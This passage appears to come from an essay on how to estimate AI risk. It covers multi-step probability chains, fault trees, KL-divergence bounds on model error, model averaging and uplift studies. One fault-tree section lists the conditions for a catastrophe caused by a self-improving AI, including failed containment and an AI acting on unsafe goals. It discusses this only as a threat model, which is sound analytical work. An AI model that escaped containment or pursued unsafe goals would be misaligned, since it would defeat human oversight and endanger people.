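Some critics of Carlsmith's model think that doubts about its structure should raise the estimate. They object that if a harm requires many steps, and the analyst gives each step a moderate probability, the product will be small almost regardless of the subject.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) provide a clear example in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, although they estimate the arrival of a technology rather than a harm. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The last column of the table shows what happens if each condition is half as likely to fail.

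| Condition, by 2043 | Their estimate | Half the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% | 80% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people | 40% | 70% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 58% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 80% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 73% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 85% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
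| War does not derail progress | 70% | 85% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 97.5% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 12% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say this could mislead if they overlooked alternative paths, or if they estimated each step without really assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded. They reply that their steps are general enough to cover many paths, and that they adjusted for earlier successes, for example by assuming that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does.

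This is a fair answer to the charge that the method must be wrong, since the product rule is valid if the conditional probabilities are right. But the estimate is still fragile. Halving each chance of failure raises the result thirtyfold, and few people could defend a 70% estimate against an 85% one for regulation or war in such an unfamiliar world. Smaller errors also compound if they are in the same direction. If an expert's estimates are each a tenth too low, the product is 41% too low with five steps and 65% too low with ten. This compounding, like the correlations between steps, is a reason not to split them too finely. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also thought that more detail can give a false sense of accuracy where data are sparse.

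A chain also makes it easy to update too little. If someone learned that the first two conditions hold, setting only those two probabilities to 100% would raise the result from 0.4% to 1.7%. But rapid success with algorithms and learning would probably also be evidence about costs and robots, so those estimates should change too.

A fault tree can show which conditions a scenario really requires. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one from the published literature for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, and then causes a global catastrophe. Near the top, six conditions must all hold:

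- Such a rise to superintelligence is possible.
- People build an AI capable of starting it.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because many were too uncertain to quantify without much more research. Guessing them could have been misleading. Someone who knew nothing about the six conditions might give each a probability of 50%, which makes the catastrophe seem unlikely, at 1 in 64. With 90% for each condition, the probability is 53%. Ignorance about the individual conditions can therefore be mistaken for confidence that the catastrophe will not happen. The six conditions apply only to this scenario, and an AI catastrophe that did not involve self-improvement would need its own tree.

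Framing the question the opposite way can reverse the bias. Nate Soares, a critic of Carlsmith's model, suggests treating catastrophe as the default and asking what would have to go right to avoid it. If survival required ten things to go right, each with a probability of 90%, the chance of catastrophe would be 65%. A long list of necessary conditions therefore biases the estimate toward whichever outcome the analyst did not break down.

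One reader of Froolow's first essay argued that an estimate should cover a range of models, and that including some with fewer required steps would raise the estimated risk substantially. Froolow agreed that structure adds uncertainty but thought that it could also lower the risk of the catastrophe in question. The reader has the stronger case if the starting estimate is low. If someone gives 80% weight to the race model, with its risk of 6.7%, and 20% to a model in which catastrophe is the default and has a probability of 60%, the average is 17%. The 60% is illustrative because Soares attached no probabilities to his steps, but even a modest weight on such a model more than offsets the reduction that Froolow found. Someone who considers the default model very implausible could reasonably reject this conclusion.

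### How far a wrong component can move the result

An analyst can ask how much the result could change under any network close enough to the current one, instead of inventing a specific alternative. *Model Uncertainty and Correctability for Directed Graphical Models* (Birmpa, Feng and colleagues, 2022) measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an alternative model Q and the current model P, this is the average of ln(Q/P), with outcomes weighted by their probability under Q. The alternatives may have different probabilities, extra arrows or fewer nodes, as long as the divergence is at most a chosen limit, η.

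Searching through all of these networks would be impossible, but Birmpa and colleagues prove that the search reduces to minimising over a single number, c. For a quantity f whose mean under the current model is m,

largest possible increase in the mean = min over c > 0 of [ln E(e^(c(f − m))) + η] / c

where E is the average under the current model. A similar formula gives the largest decrease. The limits are exact for small enough η, because some Bayesian network within the allowed distance reaches them.

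In the safeguard example, the original probability of harm is 10%, and a limit of η = 0.044 allows it to be anywhere from about 2.4% to 20%. The size of η is easier to judge in terms of evidence. If the 20% model were true, an analyst would need about 67 independent cases, on average, for the evidence to favour it over the 10% model by twenty to one. An analyst with far fewer cases has little basis for ruling out the 20% model.

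The same method can rank the parts of a network if the analyst applies the whole allowance to one table at a time and leaves the others unchanged. With η = 0.044, an error in the probability of a bypass can raise the probability of harm to 14.8%, while errors in the table for harm can raise it to 18.3%. If both tables are equally doubtful, the analyst should check the table for harm first. If one rests on much better data, it should get a smaller η. Birmpa and colleagues used such a ranking in a network for choosing fuel-cell materials, then improved the most influential parts with better data or a richer model. They note that the usual slope-based and variance-based methods cannot produce this ranking, because they vary the parameters but keep the model's form.

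The method is less useful for rare disasters. If the current estimate is one in a billion, the same η of 0.044 allows probabilities up to about 1 in 300, which is too wide a range for most decisions. If the network gives an event a probability of exactly zero, every alternative in which the event can happen is infinitely far from it. The bounds may therefore exclude a pathway that nobody has imagined. Choosing η is also difficult without data, which the chemists had and analysts of AI risk mostly lack.

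### Comparing models and testing their parts

Analysts can also build several networks and treat the choice between them as another uncertain input. Suppose one model of the safeguards puts the probability of harm at 10% and another, with more routes to harm, puts it at 30%, each with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If the first has a weight of 80%, the combined mean is 14%. The combined variance is

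6² + 0.8 × 0.2 × (30 − 10)² = 36 + 64 = 100

so the standard deviation is 10 points. The choice of model accounts for 64% of the variance, which neither model would show on its own. It is better to report the two estimates as well as the average, since 14% is not what either model predicts.

Jackson and colleagues recommend such ensembles and cite weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its predictive record. The weights adjust quickly when the models' predictions for common events differ. In the example above, ten independent cases without harm would reduce the second model's weight from 20% to about 2%, if its 30% were exact. But if the models' risk estimates were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, ten harmless cases would only reduce the second model's weight to 19.8%. So for catastrophic AI risks, the weights will remain mostly a matter of judgement.

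Agreement between models is reassuring only if they could have failed separately. Ord and colleagues show that if two independent safety arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. AI risk models that use the same benchmarks, experts and list of attack steps are likely to share many of their errors.

Experiments can test parts of a model even if nobody can test the whole. In an uplift study, researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare how well the two groups perform a task. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with a risk model's estimates before using the results to update the model. They also expect such studies to become more necessary, because real attacks in which AI played no part will become harder to find.

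A single study may not be very precise. Suppose one assumption in a network is that AI raises novices' chance of completing one step from 20% to 40%. A trial with 50 people in each group would measure that difference with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. It could probably show that AI helps, but it could not reliably distinguish a rise of 20 points from one of 10. It also would not show whether attackers need that step at all.

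Another check is whether attribution gives the same ranking when the estimates come from different experts. Jackson and colleagues regard a stable ranking as a sign that a model is internally coherent, but not that it is accurate. The AND gate for the two pumps would easily pass this check even though it leaves out the flood.

Ord and colleagues suggest checking a model's predictions for smaller, more common events, which is a better test of its structure. Both pump models predict about ten single failures per 1,000 pump-years, so records of individual pumps cannot distinguish them. But over 500 plant-years, the AND gate predicts 0.05 joint failures and the flood model predicts about four. An analyst who counted joint failures could discover the missing link before a joint failure led to a serious accident.
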